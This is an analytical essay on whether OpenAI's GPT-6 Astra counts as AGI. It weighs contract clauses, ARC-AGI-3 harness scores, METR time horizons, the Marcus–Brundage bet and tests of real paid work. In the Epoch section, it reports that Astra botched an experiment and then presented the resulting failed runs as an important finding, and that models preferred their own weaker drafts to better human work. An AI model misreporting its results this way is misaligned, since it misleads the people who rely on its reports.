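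Huang had already declared AGI once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). He also has an obvious commercial interest in the claim, because OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised 400,000 more chips when he made the announcement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

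### The contract clause

If OpenAI had declared AGI under its old agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology. From October 2025, a panel of experts would have had to verify the declaration. AI Now Institute also cites a December 2024 news report that the companies had a financial definition of AGI. Such a definition measures how well a system sells, so a narrow but popular product could meet it, while a far more capable system that OpenAI gave away would not.

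By September 2026 this arrangement had ended. The companies had replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), and Brockman told reporters that the term no longer had anything to do with the contract. So the expert panel never had to rule on Astra. Brockman's remarks are also weaker evidence than a formal declaration would have been, because OpenAI no longer had to prove its claim. Under the old terms, it would have had to defend that claim before experts, with Microsoft's rights at stake.

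### A test of learning

Much of the excitement about Astra came from its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the computer scientist François Chollet co-founded. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and gives little credit for skills it already has. He would see more intelligence in a person who plays chess decently after a weekend than in a program that plays much better after millions of practice games, because the person learned far more from each game.

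ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". This is a broad-competence standard, but an unusual one, because it depends on how efficiently a system can learn skills rather than which skills it already has. A system that already did every job in an office could fail it if it needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn the next job.

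The earlier ARC benchmarks were sets of static puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the second set. Astra scores 95% on puzzles of the same kind, but it didn't have to run within the contest's limits.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short, turn-based games. Players aren't told the rules or even the goal, so they have to experiment to learn how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan their moves. The games require only very basic knowledge, so training on large amounts of internet text should be little help.

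ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If the median is 40, a system that finishes in 35 actions has beaten the baseline, and one that finishes in 400 has solved the level but learned it inefficiently. The baseline excludes players who gave up, so it is somewhat harder to match than the typical player's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of people's games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

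Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes, in which one short line might record the turn, the player's position and which way the player was facing. A person who played fifty such games would probably get better at them, but Huxiu objects that Astra discards its notation after each game and so builds up nothing from one task to the next.

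### One model, two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much hidden reasoning the model does.

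| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100.

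In the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no hidden reasoning as with a little. OpenAI reported in July that the harness threw away the model's hidden reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. This may explain the result, because a model that does no hidden reasoning has less to lose and may put more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps.

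OpenAI's complaint concerned an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. These settings help a great deal, but they can't account for all of Astra's 99.9%, since Sol scored far lower with them.

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise.

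Which score describes "the system" depends on what counts as the system. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reads 62.7% as closer to the ability of the model alone and 99.9% as the ability of a complete system tuned for the purpose. The Next Web makes the same distinction and adds that OpenAI sells the model, not the assembled system. This last point is only partly right, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on and that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

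The 99.9% figure seems fairer for a comparison with people, because ARC Prize's human players could remember their thinking from one move to the next and didn't have to rely on notes alone. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same one. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. It is reasonable to expect this of a very capable system, which ought to know what to write down, but it is more than the human players had to do.

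A harness can also contribute much more than memory, which makes a perfect score hard to interpret. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model that had scored 30.2%, cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. If the right harness can get an older model to a perfect score, then such a score can't by itself show that AGI has arrived.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this about Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people do has neither. For example, someone running a payroll for a month may have to deal with a manager who changes her mind and an employee who hasn't reported his new address.

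Astra didn't stand out for long. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't name the harness used for each score, but it evidently mixes two, since its GPT-6 figure matches the result with the adapter and its GPT-5.6 figure matches the result with the standard harness. This may exaggerate some of the gaps between the leaders and lower-scoring models, such as xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10% and the newest DeepSeek model at 5.8%. That DeepSeek model scores 78% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

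### Astra's other results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives results on dozens of other tests. These four show how much they vary:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks in ordinary computer programs | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
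| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |

吴 concludes that Astra comes close to people or surpasses them when the rules are clear and somebody can check the answer, but still fails often when the work is long and the goal is vague. The percentages fit this conclusion but can't prove it, because the tests differ in difficulty and OpenAI gives no human scores for them. Without those scores, 41.4% might be worse or better than an office worker would do. Still, that score suggests that an employer would have to check Astra's work on this kind of task.

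Astra was not clearly the best model of its day either. On an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, it scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its all-round ability should probably call Fable 5.1 AGI too, and would have trouble explaining why Sol didn't qualify. The case for Astra as a turning point must depend on particular abilities, such as learning new games and operating software.

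Small differences in these figures mean little, because The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five of the published scores after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. But revisions of that size would not close the gap between the scores for mathematics and office work.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

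p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds, and b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Huxiu gives Astra a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%, and describes these as how long it can work independently. METR rejects that interpretation because a horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and agents are usually several times faster. The figures are also probably from an earlier model, since a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours at 80% in the spring. As of August 2026, before Astra's release, the newest model on METR's list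 was an early version of that preview.

Whichever model the two figures describe, its horizon depends heavily on the reliability required. By the formula above, a model with those horizons would have a 90% chance of success only on tasks of about 18 minutes, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, so the 20-second figure is an extrapolation that could be badly wrong. Still, a company that can tolerate only one mistake in a hundred shouldn't plan around the 50% horizon.

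A 50% chance of success is also an average across tasks, and the agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again won't help with a task that the model always fails, but an employer could learn which tasks to trust it with.

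METR's measurements have become less certain as models have improved. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When it introduced these tasks, METR (2026) noted that only five of the 31 that take people at least eight hours had measured human times, with the rest estimated. In a later post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the analysis cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

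No horizon corresponds to AGI. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its experts, like new hires, start out knowing nothing about the project. METR says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate every job, since most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score.

### Other proposed tests

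Brockman and Huang had not given a standard for AGI, so AGI Society tried to supply one by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that none of them is generally accepted. Some require a body, such as the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Others have results only for Astra's predecessors, such as the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it.

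The comparison should also keep the abilities of different systems separate. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The result is impressive evidence of what AI can do, but Astra should be credited only with making the proof checkable.

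One of the standards on AGI Society's list is a December 2024 bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and both men agree that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. Judges accepted by both men will decide. The table lists the tasks alongside the evidence from Astra and other recent OpenAI systems.

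| Task | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | OpenAI's launch results include no such test |
| Do the same for a new novel | Astra finds details in very long texts almost perfectly, which is easier than explaining motives |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | Doubtful, since Astra still makes things up |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Strong for turn-based games |
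| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise from a legal software company, but no error rate |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Weak, with 53% on a coding test called FrontierCode |
| Write books that could win a Pulitzer | None |
| Write screenplays that could win an Oscar | None |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Strong, if the judges accept the Navier–Stokes proof as science |
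| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Strong, but the suggested test is 20 successes out of 20 |

On this reading, three of the ten are within reach or already met, well short of eight. But Marcus wrote at Astra's launch, in a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten. An automated news summary, 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that he allowed one or two a few days later, but doesn't identify them.

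The rules are easier for AI to meet than those of the Metaculus questions in one respect. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, provided that building one would take only around a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Brundage's side could therefore still win if nobody had built an AI to write screenplays for lack of commercial interest.

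The threshold of eight is severe, though. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that completed all the ordinary and expert tasks would score six and lose. It would also need two of the hardest four, and only one of those, turning written proofs into checkable form, isn't prize-level work. So it would need at least one achievement worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize, which hardly any human has. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts.

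The first half of that objection is sound, but the second is unfair to Marcus, because he published the tasks twenty months before Astra existed. He could use an easier standard, the cognitive-ability score that he helped develop and that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, but nobody seems to have graded Astra on it.

### Whether AGI had already arrived

Some researchers think AGI arrived years before Astra. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, declared that it was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas complains that people who say AGI now often mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious. In his view, a low score on AutomationBench shows only that Astra is not very skilled at office work, and it is still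 general because one can ask it to attempt almost anything.

This is close to how the researchers who popularised the term used it, to contrast with a program that only plays chess. It also sets the threshold at a real change in what machines could do. But it makes AGI much less interesting to forecast. The general systems of 2023 included GPT-4, which scored zero for memory storage and for on-the-spot reasoning on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, and which no employer could have trusted to run anything for a month.

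In their *Nature* comment of February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks went further and argued that AI already had human-level intelligence. They compare machines with individual people, which gives them a good answer to Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute. Walsh told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and would eat his hat if it didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. But no single person has all human cognitive capabilities either, and clever adults fail at some things children find easy.

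The answer works less well for abilities that nearly every person has. We wouldn't doubt an accountant's intelligence because she was tone-deaf, but we would worry if she had to read her own notes each morning to find out where she worked. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI might require a model that keeps learning as it goes. Brockman replied that it didn't matter whether a system stored its memories inside the model or in a scratchpad, as long as it could learn and adapt. He seems right in principle, but whether a scratchpad is good enough has to be tested, and a long trial on a real job would test it much better than a set of short games.

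Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the way today's models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether Astra meets this standard, because it counts only the actions Astra takes after a game begins and leaves out the enormous amount of text and computing used to train it. If efficiency means getting a lot from little experience, Astra's training should presumably count too, and there it does far worse than any child. However, Bach's standard concerns how a machine acquires its abilities, and an employer or a displaced worker may care only about the abilities themselves.

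Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and found that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. This is an odd objection to human-level AI, since a machine that matched Goertzel at everything he tried would meet a high human standard. His better objection is that Astra lacks a creative spark. The Navier–Stokes proof, which a different model found, makes it harder to say the same of AI in general.

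Forrester quotes Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". That is a fair criticism of Huang, but Agüera y Arcas, Norvig and the four San Diego professors gave both. Huxiu takes the disagreement itself as a sign that AGI hasn't arrived, because real AGI would have ended the dispute. This would follow only if everyone used the same definition of AGI. For example, a prediction made in 2020 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 would have come true three years before that deadline by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard. The same prediction would still lack the necessary evidence under ARC Prize's definition, and would look wrong when judged by Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks.

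## Tests of AI on real paid work

Marcus and Brundage's list mixes ordinary professional tasks with prize-winning work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI only in terms of economically valuable work, as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most of it. The definition dates from April 2018, when The Next Web reported it in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).

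To test this, a tester has to decide how to add up different kinds of work. "Most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most pay. If machines beat people in 60 of 100 occupations, but those 60 employ only a third of all workers, machines do most work when it is counted by occupation but not when it is counted by number of workers.

No existing test comes close to covering most work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the official US list of occupations and their tasks. The benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5%). Mercor sells data for testing AI, so it has a reason to point out gaps, and AI may well be good at some untested tasks. But a perfect score on all 29 benchmarks wouldn't show that a system had met the charter's definition. Each test samples paid work, and the result depends heavily on which tasks are included.

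### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took its sample of work from its own staff. Its researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand his tasks over to AI, which failed at all of them. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger test that Epoch ran in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research. Each model started with a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

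The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. Epoch graded the work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The best results were in data-centre research, where two Claude models analysed a site as well as a contractor would.

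In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that these percentages are the share of an employee's requirements that the work meets, and that Epoch would hand a task over only at 100%. If a report has to meet twenty requirements and a model's draft meets thirteen, the draft scores 65%. An editor still has to find and fix the seven faults, and finding them may take nearly as long as writing the report. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

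GPT-6 Astra made an especially bad mistake in the October round. It ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

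The November failures were similar. Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last fault matters for whether a system is "highly autonomous", as the charter puts it, because a system that can't tell its own weak draft from a good one needs someone else to check it.

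The two leading models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, where Fable set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On Epoch's own tasks, Astra was 17 points behind Fable, a difference that ordinary benchmarks didn't reveal.

No model passed a single task, but two features of the test limit what this result shows. First, Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, so the remaining tasks are always ones AI hasn't mastered. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Second, employees get comments on their drafts and revise them, whereas the models had one attempt. The fairest comparison would be with an employee's first draft, which might not score 100% either.

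The sample is also tiny and comes from one research group. The results are good evidence that these models couldn't replace Epoch's staff in November 2026, but weak evidence about whether they could replace bookkeepers or lawyers.

### One document or a whole project

Two broader tests compare AI with professionals from many fields. For one of them, GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. People in these occupations do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker. Other experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

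The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients on Upwork. One project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

The table draws on Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

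| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written for the test | 240, from real commissions |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Success | The AI's work wins or ties | The AI's work is at least as good |
| Score of GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Top score | 74% in February 2026 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 15.8% in July 2026 (Claude Fable 5) |

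GPT-5.2 looks equal to most professionals on one test but nearly useless on the test of freelance projects. Both tests count a tie as a success, so the pass mark can't explain the difference. The evidence on length is mixed. The freelance projects take people four times as long, which makes length a more likely reason, but when the Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they took a person, the models did no worse on the long ones.

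The kind of work probably matters most. Language models are better with text than with images, sound and 3D shapes, and the Remote Labor Index largely tests work with the latter. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

Limited time and software also lowered the models' early scores. Brand and Burnham point out that the first round of the Remote Labor Index gave models an hour per project and few of the programs they needed. By the summer of 2026, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from the better setup. Fable 5 also had $150 per project, three times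 the usual budget, because it costs more to run.

The first figure for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Even if the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, well above the next best model's 8.3%.

Brand and Burnham stress that neither test resembles a job. The model gets a complete brief and all the files it needs, works alone and hands in a result, without a client changing the request halfway through or company policy getting in the way. They expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time checking the results, much as programmers do now, without losing their whole jobs to it.

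This limit matters because GDPval, taken literally, would mean that AGI has already been achieved. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people, so ties shouldn't count. In February 2026, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's in 60% of tasks. If GDPval is a fair sample of valuable work, and following a complete brief is autonomous enough, then OpenAI had met its own definition about seven months before Brockman announced the AGI era. Judged by the Remote Labor Index instead, AI still fails about five projects in six.

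### Choosing the pass mark and the work

The pass mark can change a result as much as the choice of task. Fortune (2026) reports on an MIT study that scored AI's work from 1 to 9. A 7 meant the work was "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits. Models from late 2025 reached that score in about 65% of tasks, but their chance of a "superior" 9 never exceeded 50%. A 7 might satisfy an employer who needs routine letters, but the word "outperform" in the charter suggests a standard closer to 9.

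The 65% in the MIT study means that AI's work was good enough to use in about two tasks out of three. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 65% at Epoch, but its work was not good enough to use in any task. A headline giving only the percentage would make the two results look the same.

People also disagree about which work to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They expect the best models to matter most in a few expensive fields, so their own test has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it, ahead of Fable 5.2, which had ranked above Astra at Epoch. Their choice of fields makes sense for tracking the progress of the best models, but it is a poor way to test the charter's definition,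 because a system could master all those fields and still be unable to do most of the work in the economy.

### Right once and right every time

An employer also needs to know whether a system that does a task well once will do it well again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 136 groups of four questions that most people find easy. The questions in each group differ only in details, such as names or the layout of a picture. In one question, the system is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

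Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, a model passed a group of four questions only if all 16 of its answers were right, four for each question. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

The stricter score punishes occasional mistakes heavily. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

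C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. With five correct answers, this is 5/15, so a single mistake in six tries cuts the chance of a perfect result to a third.

Even so, the models did better than they would have if all 16 answers were independent. The top five averaged 96.9% on a single try, which would give them a 0.969^16, or about 60%, chance of getting 16 independent answers right. The real figure was 86%, much closer to the 88% expected for four independent answers (0.969^4). Models tend to give the same verdict each time they see the same question, so asking it four times adds little risk of failure compared with changing the question. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question hardly predicted whether a model would fail another in the same group.

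A successful trial of an AI system is less reassuring to an employer than a successful trial of a person, because a model may read one chart correctly every time and misread a nearly identical one. Real work seldom repeats exactly, so a model that did well in the trial may still fail on a new invoice or payslip.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for models by keeping only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than on typical easy questions. People working with only pen and paper or a plain notepad answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the single-try score of 12 of the 18 models. Nobody measured how often a person could get 16 answers in a row right, so the 86% figure doesn't show whether the models are more or less reliable than people.

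People did worst on logic, while 73% of the models' wrong answers were visual errors, such as miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. The same weakness would hurt a model on the Remote Labor Index, where much of the work is visual.

### How errors add up over a job

If a system errs independently on a fraction e of a job's steps, the chance that it finishes n steps without a mistake is

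(1 − e)^n

The table applies this to a payroll clerk's work, counting each payslip as a step. In the last column, a checker catches nine in ten mistakes before they do harm.

| Mistakes per payslip | 20 payslips, no mistake | 200 payslips, no mistake | 200 payslips, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 54% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 1% | 82% | 13% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 98% |

The leading models' error rate on Humanity's First Exam was about 3%. A system with that error rate on payslips would almost never get a month's payroll for 200 people entirely right. To have a 90% chance, it would need to make no more than about one mistake in 1,900 payslips. It could also reach that goal by catching its mistakes, as the last column suggests. Catching nine errors in ten helps as much as making a tenth as many, so the models' preference for their own bad work at Epoch is a serious weakness.

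This calculation assumes that any mistake spoils the job, but the Remote Labor Index is evidence that freelance work is different. If the calculation held for freelance work, a model that completed 16% of ten-hour projects would complete less than 3% of twenty-hour ones, but the Center for AI Safety found no such fall. A client may accept a slightly uneven edge in a long animation, while a model that can't transcribe music will fail short jobs as well as long ones. On METR's software tasks, success does fall with length. So the calculation is a reasonable guide to payroll and software, where one fault can ruin the result, but not to all paid work.

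### A Turing test about making money

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI runs a whole business. It would pass if it could turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online, which would require it to choose a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate and advertise. Despite its name, the test fits the broad-competence reading of human-level AI, because the AI can pass without being mistaken for a person.

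Unlike GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a test like this gives the machine no complete brief, involves suppliers and customers who react to what it does, and ends with a bank balance that is hard to dispute. But the threshold is far above the ordinary human level. Few shopkeepers multiply their money by ten, so failing the test wouldn't show that a machine lacks human-level intelligence.

Luck alone could turn $100,000 into $1 million. A gambler who bets $100,000 at fair odds until she has $1 million or nothing succeeds one time in ten. Selling goods isn't gambling, but a product can become fashionable for reasons the seller didn't foresee. If 20 people each set up a machine with a 10% chance of a lucky success, there is an 88% chance that at least one machine will succeed. To count as evidence of competence, a success would need to be reported along with the failed attempts and any help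 that people gave.

People have begun to give models this kind of instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, hack some hardware and do original academic research, among other challenges. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Suleyman's machine would also have to keep the business going and make it grow.

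### Jobs and wages as evidence

Economic change could also be a sign of human-level AI, since employers would presumably use machines that could do most paid work better than people. Hong and colleagues think the quality threshold explains part of the delay in that change so far. A person still has to repair work that meets 65% of the requirements, so they expect much larger economic effects as more tasks reach 100%.

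Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly. But even with a better model, a company that wants AI to run its payroll has to give it access to the bank account, decide who answers to the tax office when it makes a mistake, and rearrange the work of everyone who used to deal with the payroll clerk.

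Labour market evidence from 2026 is hard to interpret. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), from an American think tank, finds signs of rising productivity and some contraction in entry-level jobs, but notes that people still dispute how much AI contributed to the contraction. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) warns that trade policy and the business cycle can obscure AI's effects in overall unemployment figures, so it compares occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed. Teachers, for example, are less exposed than people who work entirely remotely, because AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom.

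Better machines can also create demand for human work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, the website that supplied the projects for the Remote Labor Index, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, and the projects may have been bigger to begin with. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every task a machine learns removes a person's job.

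Dating human-level AI by its economic effects could give a date that is much too late. Suppose a machine outperforms payroll clerks in 2028, but most companies don't switch until 2038. A forecast of 2028 for the ability would be right, but someone watching employment wouldn't find out for another ten years. The date could also be too early, because clerks might lose their jobs before any machine matches them. A company might replace them with a cheap system that makes more mistakes if correcting those mistakes costs less than paying the clerks.
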